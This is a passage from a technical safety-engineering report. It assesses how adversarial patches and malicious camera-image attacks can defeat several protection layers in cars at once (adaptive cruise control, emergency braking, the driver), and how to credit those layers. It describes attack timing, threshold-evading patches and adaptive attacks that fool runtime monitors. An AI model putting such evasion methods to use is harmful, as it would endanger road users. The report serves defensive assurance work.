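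Each of these percentages comes from about 120 runs and could easily be off by a few points. The last column below is the difference between the measured rate and the product, divided by the standard error of that difference, which accounts for the uncertainty in all three rates. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2.

| Attack and AEB input | Driver and limits fail | AEB fails | Product | Measured | Difference in standard errors |
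|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, deceived | 55% | 81% | 44% | 49% | 0.8 |
| Gap, own sensor | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Lane, deceived | 54% | 60% | 33% | 53% | 3.4 |
| Lane, own sensor | 54% | 59% | 32% | 47% | 2.5 |
| Mixed, deceived | 62% | 74% | 46% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Mixed, own sensor | 62% | 58% | 36% | 48% | 2.1 |

The measured rate exceeds the product in all five rows where the two can differ, and clearly so in the lane attack. That attack succeeded in 54% of runs with the driver and limits alone, and in 53% when the deceived AEB was added. An analyst who multiplied the rates would have expected AEB to prevent 40% of the remaining accidents, but it prevented almost none.

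For the gap attack, which is closest to the motorway event, the difference of five points could be chance. The two layers still don't protect well, because each usually fails. The product of their failure rates is 44%, whereas LOPA would have given 1% by crediting each layer with a failure probability of 0.1.

The standard errors are also too small, because they treat ten repeats of one set-up as ten separate traffic situations. In the braking scenario, the car crashed in ten of the 20 attack-free runs, which is what would happen if it always crashed from one starting distance and never from the other. If repeats nearly always end the same way, 120 runs contain little more information than 12. The standard errors would then be about three times as large, and none of the differences would be convincing evidence about other roads.

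A few of the published figures are wrong or incomplete. For the driver alone in the gap attack, the paper lists 51.17% forward collisions, 0.83% lane accidents and 40% prevented, which add up to 92%. The 51.17% is probably a misprint for 59.17%, which equals 71 of 120 runs and would bring the total to 100%. In the lane attack, the rates for all layers with the deceived AEB match 58 accidents in 110 runs, not 120, and the standard error above allows for this.

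### When adding a layer causes more accidents

In LOPA, adding a layer can never increase the product, because each PFD is at most 1. In the mixed attack, however, adding the command limits to the driver doubled the share of runs with a crash or lane departure, from 31% to 62%. The difference is about five standard errors, assuming the runs are independent.

AEB was off in these runs, so its priority over the driver can't have caused the poor result of the full set of layers, although Chen and colleagues blame it. Switching AEB on raised the share of prevented accidents by about 12 percentage points, a gain barely distinguishable from chance.

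The limits are an obvious possible cause of the additional accidents in the mixed attack. Their cap of 3.5 m/s² would weaken the driver's braking if it also applied to the driver, but the driver did slightly better with the limits than without them in the gap attack, where braking matters most. The additional accidents were nearly all lane departures, which rose from 23% to 54% of runs, while forward collisions stayed at about 8%. A run with the driver and AEB but no limits would help to separate the causes, but the published results do not include one.

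The researchers also tried a learned backup controller that received correct sensor data and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. In the gap attack, it cut forward collisions from 83% to 2% of runs, but the car left the lane in 66%. An analyst who counted only forward collisions would have credited the controller as protection.

The extra accidents in the combined runs may therefore come from a shared weakness, from layers obstructing each other, or from both. The accident rate is the same whatever the cause. Engineers still need to know the cause, because a separate sensor removes a shared weakness but does not stop two controllers from giving conflicting commands.

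### An attack that chooses its moment

Zhou and colleagues found that an attacker can often defeat AEB even if it has its own camera. Their attack uses malicious software in the car to alter the camera image, rather than a printed patch on the road or another vehicle. The software makes small changes to the part of the image that shows the vehicle ahead and recalculates them for each frame. It starts only when the car is close to that vehicle and moving faster than it. The changes are almost invisible and make the reported gap drift rather than jump.

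They tested the attack in another simulator, CARLA, with OpenPilot approaching a slower vehicle at 60 mph. Without a driver, limits or automatic emergency braking (AEB), the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Random changes to the same part of the image caused a collision in 0.7% of runs, and optimised changes made at random times caused one in 3.5%. The attack's success therefore depended on both the timing and the pattern of the changes, but more on the pattern.

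With the driver and command limits active, 82.6% of the runs still ended in a collision. Adding an AEB that used the attacked camera did not change this rate. An AEB with its own camera, unaffected by the attack, reduced it to 48.7%. This AEB intervened in every run, but the slow drift delayed it, so it acted too late in about half of them.

If AEB did not interfere with the driver, it failed in 59% of the cases in which the driver and limits had failed (48.7 / 82.6). In Chen and colleagues' gap attack, an AEB with its own sensor failed in none of these cases. The software versions, simulators and scenarios differ, so the attacker's timing may not explain the whole difference. But a manufacturer that tests AEB only against a fixed error could credit it as protection when a better attack would defeat it in more than half of the cases in which the other layers fail.

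Zhou and colleagues also attacked the acceleration command instead of the image. Here, AEB used the same camera as ACC in both rows:

| What the attack alters | Collisions without AEB | Collisions with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Acceleration command | 81.9% | 20.3% |

AEB adds no protection when the attack alters the image, but it prevents three quarters of the collisions when the attack alters the command, because it still has a correct picture of the road. The researchers then replayed the exact commands that the image attack had produced, without touching the image. Only 34.5% of these runs ended in a collision, compared with 82.6% under the image attack. The difference is a fairly clean measurement of how much the shared camera raises the collision rate.

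In road tests on a Lexus running OpenPilot, the attack lengthened the reported gap by 15.3 metres on average. In the full test, the car hit a life-size model, made of plastic pipe with a picture of a car's rear on it, even though AEB was on. Radar may barely detect plastic pipe, so the crash is weak evidence about how AEB would perform behind a real vehicle. The warning time is more informative. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds that both studies allow a driver.

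### The beta factor

Engineers in the process and railway industries seldom have such experiments, and usually allow for common causes with the beta factor, β. It is the share of a component's failures that also hit its twin. If each of two identical components has a PFD of *q*, the probability that both fail is

β*q* + (1 − β)²*q*².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *q* = 0.1 and no shared failures, the result is 0.01, the same as LOPA's product. It rises to 0.018 when β is 10% and to 0.1 when β is 100%, where the second component adds no protection.

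The general safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β. Engineers answer questions about design, operation and maintenance, add up the scores and read off a value. The method is quick and much better than ignoring common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen quote the standard's definition of a common-cause failure in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The definition does not require the cause to be a fault inside the equipment, so it covers an adversarial patch that deceives both ACC and AEB.

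A single β still can't describe the motorway car, because the fraction of failures that ACC and AEB share depends on the cause. If a memory cell fails in ACC's own part of the processor, AEB may be unaffected, so β is near zero. If a patch corrupts the distance estimate that both use, β is near one. An average of the two would be right only for one ratio of hardware faults to attacks, and attackers set that ratio by choosing how often to attack.

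Chen and colleagues' lane attack can be used to estimate how large the shared part can be. Suppose something defeats both the driver and AEB in some share of runs, and they fail independently in the rest. That share has to be 44% of all runs, or about 80% of the driver's failures, to reproduce the measured 47% with AEB on its own sensor. A checklist would hardly give a value that high for a person and a machine with a separate sensor.

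### Demands that are hard for every layer

Two layers can fail together even if they share no part, because some situations are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarises their key idea as a probability of failure that differs from one demand to the next.

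Call the difficulty of a demand *θ*, the probability that a newly written program fails on it. On any one demand, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability *θ*². The rate that matters in practice is the average of *θ*² over all the demands the system meets. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

probability that both fail = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

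Suppose no program fails on four demands in five, and each program fails half the time on the fifth, which is harder. Each program's average failure probability is 0.1, and multiplying the averages for two programs gives a 0.01 probability that both fail. But both fail on a quarter of the hard demands, which are a fifth of the total, so the true probability is 0.05. The difference of 0.04 is the variance in failure probability across demands. The product would be correct only if every demand were equally hard.

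*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews research on the subject and concludes that software versions cannot be assumed to fail independently. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that in experiments, systems of several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions, though much less reliable than independence would suggest. If two versions each have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, the claim that together they achieve 10⁻⁶ is, according to the 2004 paper, hard to justify and "rarely (if ever) correct".

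AEB and a driver differ far more than two programs do, so each demand has a separate difficulty for each of them. The variance then becomes a covariance between these difficulties, which is positive if the same demands, such as ice, a short gap or sudden braking ahead, are hard for both. The covariance can also be negative, since darkness hampers a driver but not a radar, while a radar may miss a stationary car that a driver sees easily. Littlewood and Strigini cite a model by Littlewood and Miller in which deliberately different designs can, at least in theory, fail together less often than independent ones would.

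### When the attacker picks the demand

The averages in the Eckhardt–Lee formula depend on how often each demand occurs in use, which Littlewood and colleagues call the demand profile. In ordinary traffic, this profile depends on roads, weather and other drivers, and a test fleet can sample it, but in an attack the attacker chooses the demand.

In the example with five demands, an attacker would always pick the hard one. Each program would then fail 50% of the time instead of 10%, and both would fail together 25% of the time instead of 5%. These figures still understate the problem because they treat the programs as unknown, whereas the software in a car is fixed and either handles a particular image correctly or does not. If an attacker finds an image that both AEB and ACC handle incorrectly, both will fail every time it appears.

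The size of the shared weak spot therefore matters much less than before. An attacker needs only one image in it, and the tests of transfer between networks suggest that a search can often find one.

Littlewood and Strigini defend using probability here against the objection that attackers act on purpose. The attacker knows what they intend to do, but the system's owner doesn't know when an attack will come or whether it will succeed, and probability is the way to express that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini add that once somebody discovers a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it, so the rate of intrusions before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate after it. This qualification closely fits the motorway patch.

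The analyst therefore needs two estimates of joint failure for the motorway car, one for ordinary demands and one for demands an attacker has chosen. Millions of kilometres of ordinary driving can support the first estimate but contribute almost nothing to the second.

### Companies and researchers that multiply sensor channels

Some published safety arguments depend on multiplying the failure rates of perception channels. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds one subsystem that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a car with both has a significantly longer mean time between failures. According to the company's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, the separation can also reduce the data needed to validate each subsystem from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

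If two subsystems err independently, a company needs far less testing to demonstrate a low combined error rate. Suppose a car may make a dangerous perception error at most once in 100 million hours. To demonstrate this directly with 95% confidence, the company needs about 300 million hours without an error. If two independent subsystems each err in at most one hour out of 10,000, the chance that both err in the same hour is at most one in 100 million. Demonstrating one error in 10,000 hours takes only about 30,000 error-free hours for each subsystem.

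If 1% of each subsystem's errors have a cause that affects both, the subsystems err together once in a million hours, a hundred times more often than the target allows. To rule this out by driving, the company would have to run both subsystems side by side for 300 million hours, which is the test it wanted to avoid. Testing them separately therefore saves driving only if the company has evidence other than mileage that they fail independently.

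Part of that support comes from physics, because fog, darkness and printed ink affect cameras and radar very differently. Each of Mobileye's subsystems can also drive the car alone, which most redundant sensors cannot do. However, both subsystems face the same traffic, and whatever combines their outputs can introduce its own errors. In an article carried by MacSurfer, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid says of Mobileye's approach that combining systems multiplies the possible ways to fail.

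Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, set out such a calculation in full, for a driverless freight train. Their detector has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and either can raise the alarm. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles:

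- Both channels of a module miss an obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹.
- The train meets an obstacle or poor visibility twice a day, which gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour.

The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design appears to be 300 times better than necessary, even with cameras alone.

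Unlike many who multiply failure probabilities, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two channels' marked pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developers retrain the network. The test could well reveal that two channels rely on the same features. But the safety argument needs independent errors, and two channels could use different parts of an obstacle and still both miss it.

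At two demands a day, the tolerable rate allows only about 1.2 joint misses by all six channels per million obstacles. A statistical test on a few thousand images can't detect a shared weakness that small. Showing directly that the channels meet this rate would take about 2.5 million images of obstacles without a single joint miss.

A patch that deceives all six channels would use up the whole allowance if one train met it once in about 1,100 years. Gleirscher and colleagues do not calculate this case, but they advise developers to check first that the network is free of adversarial examples. They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, and they suggest certifying the detector under UL 4600 instead.

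### A small share of attacks

Once an analyst has separate estimates for ordinary and attacked demands, combining them is simple. Suppose AEB and the driver each deserve a PFD of 0.1 in ordinary traffic and fail independently there, so that they fail together with a probability of 0.01. Under attack, suppose they fail together with a probability of 0.49, as in Chen and colleagues' gap attack with the deceived AEB. If a share *a* of all demands are attacks, the total is

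0.01 × (1 − *a*) + 0.49 × *a*.

This reaches 0.02 when *a* is 2.1%, so if an attacker arranged one in 48 emergencies, there would be twice as many crashes as the two credits imply.

Measuring each layer separately would barely reveal this. With attacks on 2% of demands, the driver's overall PFD rises from 0.10 to 0.109 and AEB's from 0.10 to 0.114. Both still round to 0.1. Multiplying them gives a 0.012 probability that both layers fail on a demand, but the true figure is 0.020. An attack acts like difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because it is rare but makes a demand harder for both layers at once.

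If each of 500,000 cars in a fleet has one emergency a year that calls on the layers, 2% of those emergencies is 10,000 attacks a year. With only 100 attacks, the expected number of crashes rises from 5,000 to about 5,050. But 49 of the 100 attacked cars would be expected to crash, compared with one if the claimed credits were correct. A manufacturer can therefore have an accurate PFD for its fleet and still underestimate the crash risk of attacked cars by a factor of 49.

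The stronger the claim for ordinary traffic, the fewer attacks it takes to spoil it. The table keeps the joint failure under attack at 0.49:

| Joint failure claimed for ordinary traffic | Share of attacks that doubles the total |
|---|---|
| 0.14 (driver 0.28, AEB 0.5) | 40% |
| 0.01 (two credits of 0.1) | 2.1% |
| 0.001 (three credits of 0.1) | 0.2% |

The first row uses a failure rate from the track tests and the rough PFD from crash statistics. A rare attack would add little to the risk calculated from these figures, because the layers already fail together in one emergency out of seven. At the other extreme, if a patch defeated the freight train's six channels half the time, one attack in about 120 million demands would double the calculated risk.

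## Redesigning the layers and recording what may be claimed

In the motorway car's current design, neither the driver nor AEB can be credited as protection against the patch, because the driver has too little time to react and AEB relies on the distance estimate that the patch corrupts. A manufacturer that wants a credit has to change the design and then show that the change removes a cause the layers share. Some popular remedies make the attack harder but don't remove a shared cause.

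### AEB with its own radar and its own trigger

A separate radar removes the dependence on a shared distance estimate. Printed ink does not change the radar echo, so the radar measures 30 metres even when the camera module outputs 45. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) assume a similar division of work in a controller that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They consider radar dependable enough to measure the distance directly, and use a learned model only to estimate the road's grip.

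AEB also needs its own decision path. The radar is of little use if AEB waits for the camera to confirm the obstacle, or if AEB's braking command passes through ACC's limit of 3.5 m/s². An assessor can check this on a test bench by replaying the same radar recording three times, with the camera module reporting the obstacle at 30 metres, at 45 metres and not at all. If AEB requests the same braking at the same moment each time, it does not depend on the camera.

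The trigger threshold matters as much as the sensor. A radar-based AEB that triggers at a TTC of 2 seconds starts braking 2.0 seconds after the vehicle ahead does, and the limit is about 2.1 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, the car still crashes. Triggering at a TTC of 2.5 seconds starts the braking after 1.8 seconds, which leaves time for the brakes to respond. The earlier trigger also causes more unwanted braking, because a car closing at 10 metres a second now brakes 25 metres behind the other vehicle instead of 20.

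To claim one LOPA credit, the manufacturer would need the bench test and at least 29 varied track runs without a failure. The target must reflect radar as a real vehicle does. Some runs should simulate an attacker who controls the approach, since the slowly drifting attack by Zhou and colleagues often defeated even an AEB with its own camera. Every $50 of extra hardware per car adds $25 million across 500,000 cars. A lidar could replace the radar for protection against a flat patch.

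### Cross-checks and the errors they let through

A car with both sensors can also compare their distance readings and treat the camera as unreliable if they differ by more than, say, 10%. An attacker who knows this will keep the error just under 10%. ACC then settles at 41 metres instead of 30, and hard braking has to start within about 2.5 seconds instead of 2.1. The attack still succeeds, but the check limits the error. A manufacturer should therefore report the largest error that gets past the check, using patches designed to stay below the threshold to find it.

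The rule for settling disagreements can undo the protection that an independent sensor provides. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes N-version programming, in which an adjudicator compares the outputs of differently designed components and decides which to use. Suppose the adjudicator takes the middle of three distances, two from networks behind the same camera and one from the radar. If a patch deceives both networks, the distances might be 45, 45 and 30 metres, and the adjudicator would choose 45. Taking the shortest distance would give 30, but the car would then also drop back whenever the radar picked up a false echo.

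A car without radar can still check whether a reported distance is physically plausible by calculating how wide the vehicle ahead would have to be at that distance to fill the same angle in the image. If a lorry 2.5 metres wide is 30 metres away but is reported at 45 metres, the implied width is 3.75 metres, which is wider than any ordinary lorry. The check is much weaker behind a car 1.8 metres wide, because an attacker can overstate the gap by 40% and the implied width is still only 2.5 metres, which is normal for a lorry.

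Another check compares the change in the reported gap with the closing speed. While ACC closes the true gap from 45 metres to 30, the reported gap shrinks by 22.5 metres, but the closing speed accounts for only 15. This mismatch appears before the vehicle ahead brakes, provided that the closing speed isn't calculated from the same false distances. An attacker can avoid the mismatch by adding a constant 10 metres to the reported gap. ACC then settles at 35 metres, and hard braking has to start within 2.3 seconds. A camera-based AEB with the two-second trigger starts after 2.7 seconds, which is too late.

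Both plausibility checks are cheap because they need only software. However, they use the same image as the functions they protect, so they do not remove any shared cause of failure and cannot be credited as separate protection.

### A simple, verified channel beside the learned one

The Simplex approach pairs a complex component that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple, verifiable one that monitors it and takes over when necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to obstacle detection and builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex. The safety layer in Perception Simplex detects obstacles using a lidar and a conventional algorithm. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. From this, engineers can calculate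 the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned layer misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a standstill.

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path. The new design lets the safety layer use the learned layer's lane detection. This layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. The safety layer also sends information to the learned layer, so that a suitable planner can steer around an obstacle before the safety layer has to stop the car.

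The researchers simulated missed obstacles by recording the learned layer's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
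| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the cars with a safety layer stopped and did not finish the route. In a separate simulation with a planner that could react to the safety layer's information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Nobody attacked the system during the tests, and ten runs without a collision show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence, so an assessor should compare its assumptions with the attack sheet. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, though the researchers extend it to obstacles that move away.

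Bansal and colleagues also define independence in a way that does not suit an attack. Two functions are independent if neither passes data to the other, directly or through other functions. Lane detection and obstacle detection qualify although both use the same sensor data, and in this implementation they belong to one end-to-end network. An attacker could try to deceive both at once. For that case, the paper gives the probability that the error reaches the driving decision as

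*a* + *bc* − *abc*,

where *a* is the chance that the lane error gets there directly, *b* is the chance that the missed obstacle does, and *c* is the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.5, the result is 0.56. Without any safety layer it would be 0.92, and with Perception Simplex, which uses no learned information, 0.2. The researchers call the added risk marginal, but with these values it nearly triples.

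On the motorway, the guarantee would require a gap of 71 metres, but ACC keeps 45. A channel that treats the vehicle ahead as stationary needs 56 metres to stop from 108 km/h at 8 m/s², and the lidar in the experiment measured only twice a second, which can add another 15 metres. The safety layer also steps in when the learned layer misses an obstacle, but here the learned layer detects the patched vehicle and misjudges its position. The comparison between the layers would therefore have to cover positions as well.

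Still, this remedy separates the layers more thoroughly than any other, because the safety layer can work without the camera or the learned network. The drawback is mostly reduced availability. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) likewise consider it too conservative to stop a car for every object that a laser senses.

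### Monitors of the learned network

A runtime monitor checks the network's input, internal activity or output while the car is driving and reacts when something looks wrong. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch rather than how many unusual images they flag, because an unusual image may be harmless and an ordinary one dangerous. They expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and call for monitors designed for such inputs.

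Monitors designed to detect adversarial images also have a poor record. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detection methods by adapting the attack to each. If a monitor reads the patched image, the attacker can search for a patch that fools both the monitor and the perception network. The York guidance says that a monitor should be independent of what it monitors but "may take the same inputs". Sharing inputs is acceptable when the monitor guards against a programming error, but it leaves the patch as a common cause of failure.

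False alarms limit what the car can do in response to an alarm. The fleet of 500,000 cars drives 200 million hours a year, so a monitor with one false alarm in 1,000 hours would produce 200,000 a year. Even if it caught all of 100 attacks, 99.95% of its alarms would be false. Drivers would soon ignore it, and hard braking in response would be unacceptable.

Groß and colleagues describe a gentler response, an "uncertainty supervisor" that replaces a learned estimate with a safe default when the estimate is too uncertain. For the motorway car, the default could be the reported gap divided by 1.5. This restores the true figure during the attack, and a false alarm only makes the car follow at 67.5 metres until the alarm ends. A monitor with this response would be worth having, but it would qualify for a credit only if it also detected patches designed to evade it.

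### The Fraunhofer and York project

The University of York and two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer ran the LOPAAS project (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems) for three years with a budget of 3 million euros, according to Fraunhofer IESE's launch announcement, *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering*. Its main aim was to let autonomous vehicles drive faster and less hesitantly without becoming less safe, not to prove that layers are independent.

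They proposed replacing fixed worst-case assumptions with estimates of the current risk. Fraunhofer describes causal Bayesian networks, which represent how the factors affecting a risk depend on each other, and two main applications, robotaxis and motorway pilots for private cars. The method already worked well in warehouses, where Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. When the project ended in June 2024, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) reported a reference architecture and contributions to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in AI.

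Another component, the uncertainty wrapper, surrounds a learned model and estimates how likely the model's output is to be wrong. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), which the project partly funded, extends the wrapper to results that a system combines over time.

The distance controller by Groß and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE and Bosch shows how such estimates can shorten the gap between cars. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's. If both drive at 108 km/h, and the follower reacts after one second and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 86 metres to stop. A leader with perfect grip can stop in 46 metres, so the worst-case gap is 40 metres. If a learned model estimates that the leader has only 70% of that grip, the leader needs 66 metres, and the gap can shrink to about 21. The uncertainty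 supervisor allows this only while the estimate is certain enough. A variant, the safety margin selector, receives the uncertainty for every possible value and selects one that is cautious enough.

None of the three project announcements mentions attacks. The controller's patterns are designed to ignore the cause of uncertainty, but they may not cover attacks, because an uncertainty estimate based on ordinary test data is a poor guide to uncertainty under attack. An attacker who makes the model classify the road as slippery with high confidence would cut the gap from 40 metres to 21. The fixed worst-case value wastes road space, but it doesn't depend on a model that an attacker could manipulate.

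### Robust training and guaranteed bounds

Robust training adds attacked images to the training data. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and *Defense That Attacks* found that it can help attackers of other networks. ACC and AEB still share whatever weakness remains.

Ferreira and colleagues list two other hardening methods. One hides the gradients, which an attacker uses to improve a patch. The other, defensive distillation, trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. Carlini and Wagner broke distillation in 2017. A year later, they and Anish Athalye examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks they adapted to these seven defeated six completely and one partly. A manufacturer's tests should therefore use patches made against the finished, hardened network by people who know how the defence works.

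A guaranteed bound would be much better, because it covers every patch up to a given size, including those nobody has thought of. Bansal and colleagues consider formal verification too computationally demanding for the large networks in today's driving software, but designers can make the problem easier. For example, the car could divide the rear of a lorry, 2.5 metres wide, into eleven equal vertical strips, estimate the distance from each strip separately and use the median. A patch 60 centimetres wide can touch at most four strips. However wrong those four estimates are, the median lies between the lowest and highest estimates from the seven clean strips. If each of those seven is accurate to within 10%, so is the median.

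The guarantee no longer holds once a patch is wide enough to touch six strips, which is about 90 centimetres. It also assumes that the car finds the lorry's edges correctly and that a narrow strip contains enough information to judge distance, which may well be the hardest condition to meet.

In a LOPA sheet, robust training and guarantees belong in the description of the initiating event, not among the protection layers, because they make the event harder to cause or limit its size.

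### Which command prevails

Layers can obstruct each other, so the manufacturer also needs a rule for conflicting commands. Bansal and colleagues use a fixed order. The car follows the learned planner's command if it passes the safety check. If it fails, the planner generates another command, and if that command also fails, the car follows the safety layer's command.

A simpler rule would suit the motorway car. It would apply the strongest braking requested by ACC, AEB or the driver, with only ACC's request limited to 3.5 m/s². When the patch makes ACC request too little braking, a stronger request from AEB or the driver would take effect. However, if ACC and AEB each brake hard without reason once in 100,000 hours, the fleet will have 4,000 unwanted interventions a year.

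Exceptions need the same scrutiny. For example, Tesla's AEB stops braking if the driver accelerates hard, even if the driver pressed the wrong pedal by mistake. A rule about which layer takes priority doesn't remove any cause of failure the layers share, so it can't be credited as protection. The manufacturer still needs the rule, along with tests of the layers in every combination, to show that one layer doesn't invalidate the credit given to another.

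### Warnings that do not use the camera

If FCW uses the radar, the driver has 0.8 seconds to respond instead of 0.4, which is still very little. A warning during steady following would help far more. The radar measures 30 metres when ACC should be keeping 45, so the car could alert the driver after ten seconds at the wrong distance, a delay that avoids an alarm each time another car cuts in. The driver would then have a dedicated alarm and possibly minutes to respond, which is much closer to the position of a plant operator.

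If the radar is good enough to warn the driver about the gap, ACC should use it to keep the gap. The warning therefore makes most sense in cars whose ACC the manufacturer cannot easily change.

Eye tracking can shorten the periods in which drivers look away, and it doesn't depend on the forward camera. It does not address the drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it. Either measure needs to be supported by a test in which at least 29 drivers with the new warning all avoid the crash. The drawbacks are nuisance alarms and a new dependency on the radar, because AEB and the driver's warning now both fail if the radar does.

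### Writing the claim

For each hazardous failure, the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires one argument that a mitigation is in place and another that it is sufficient. Stating that the car has radar-based AEB doesn't show that the AEB is sufficient. The guidance covers systems that a human has to monitor, and its additional prompts for finding failures include "erroneous but credible", which describes a reported gap of 45 metres well.

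Their argument patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims to their context and evidence. It also marks the points at which a reader needs more reason for confidence, for example that the list of hazards is complete. An assessor should also ask for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. For the car with a separate radar, the entry could read:

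| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AEB prevents the collision in at least 90% of cases in which a printed patch makes the camera module overstate the gap. |
| Context | 108 km/h; true gap of 30 m; vehicle ahead brakes at up to 5 m/s²; ACC and lane centring on; named radar, brake and software versions |
| Evidence of independence | Signal path from radar to brakes; bench test with three different camera outputs |
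| Evidence of performance | At least 29 varied track runs without a collision, with the brakes' delay included |
| Evidence about side effects | Rate of unwanted braking with the same trigger |

These defeaters deserve an answer before anybody signs:

| Possible defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| AEB waits for the camera in some operating mode. | Bench test repeated in every mode |
| The radar filters out some vehicles. | Runs behind motorcycles, trailers and low loaders |
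| All runs used the same patch. | New patches made against the final software |
| The attacker also shapes the object to deceive radar. | Nothing in this evidence; the claim covers printed patches only |
| Drivers switch AEB off. | Records of how often AEB is on |

Hawkins and colleagues want the test plan to justify why the cases are sufficient and why the test environment resembles real operation. For high-risk systems, they suggest reviewers may have to come from another organisation. Evidence about the camera's network belongs in a separate argument, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for building it.

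### The credit sheet

The sheet below applies only to the event on the attack sheet. "Now" means before the manufacturer has done any of the tests.

| Entry | AEB shares the camera | AEB has a separate radar | No AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, now | C3, no credit | C3, no credit | C3, no credit |
| Reason | About 2.1 seconds to act, and the warning comes late | About 2.1 seconds to act; an earlier warning from the radar is untested | About 2.1 seconds to act, and no automatic braking if the driver fails |
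| AEB, now | No credit | No credit, but a candidate | No credit |
| Reason | It calculates TTC from the false gap | It has the true gap, but nobody has tested it against this event | There is no layer |
| Evidence that could change the AEB entry | Early braking in spite of patches made against this system | Bench test and 29 varied runs | None |
| Most that AEB could then earn | One credit | One credit | None |
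| Event frequency allowed per car, with that AEB credit | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |

The last row uses the process-industry target of 0.0001 accidents a year and gives the driver no credit. In the first car, AEB is very unlikely to earn credit. It would have to trigger very early, and even then a patch that causes a larger error could invalidate the credit.

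A manufacturer may later show that 90% of drivers also cope. It should not simply multiply this result by the one for AEB, because ice or a very short gap can defeat both layers. To show directly that the driver and AEB fail together in at most one in a hundred events, the manufacturer would need 299 runs without a crash, with both layers active and a new driver each time.

The ISO 26262 entry stays at C3 and ASIL D in all three versions. A successful AEB test does not change how well drivers can control the hazard. The test can support a lower ASIL only if the manufacturer also satisfies the rules on external measures or decomposition.

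### What to reject

An assessor should send back a claim that rests on any of the following:

- **One test set for two layers.** If engineers adjust ACC and AEB until both pass the same 1,000 patched images, a type of patch missing from the set remains untested for both. The two passes look like separate evidence and share one blind spot.
- **Patches made before the defence.** They show that the defence stops yesterday's attack.
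- **A detection score in place of a result on the road.** The claim is about collisions, so the test has to count collisions.
- **An average over several models.** A success rate of 90% may mean that every car is fairly safe or that one car in ten always fails.
- **A parts list as proof of independence.** A radar may be fitted and still have no say in when AEB brakes.
- **Finely divided driving situations.** Groß and colleagues cite a rule in ISO 26262 against listing situations in so much detail that the ASIL drops inappropriately. Splitting off gentle braking in order to claim C2 for it would be an example.

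### What withdraws a credit later

A credit applies to the car that the manufacturer tested, but cars change after approval. In 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America and relied on cameras. Such a car moves from the second column of a credit sheet to the first, even if the function keeps its name and the owner notices no difference.

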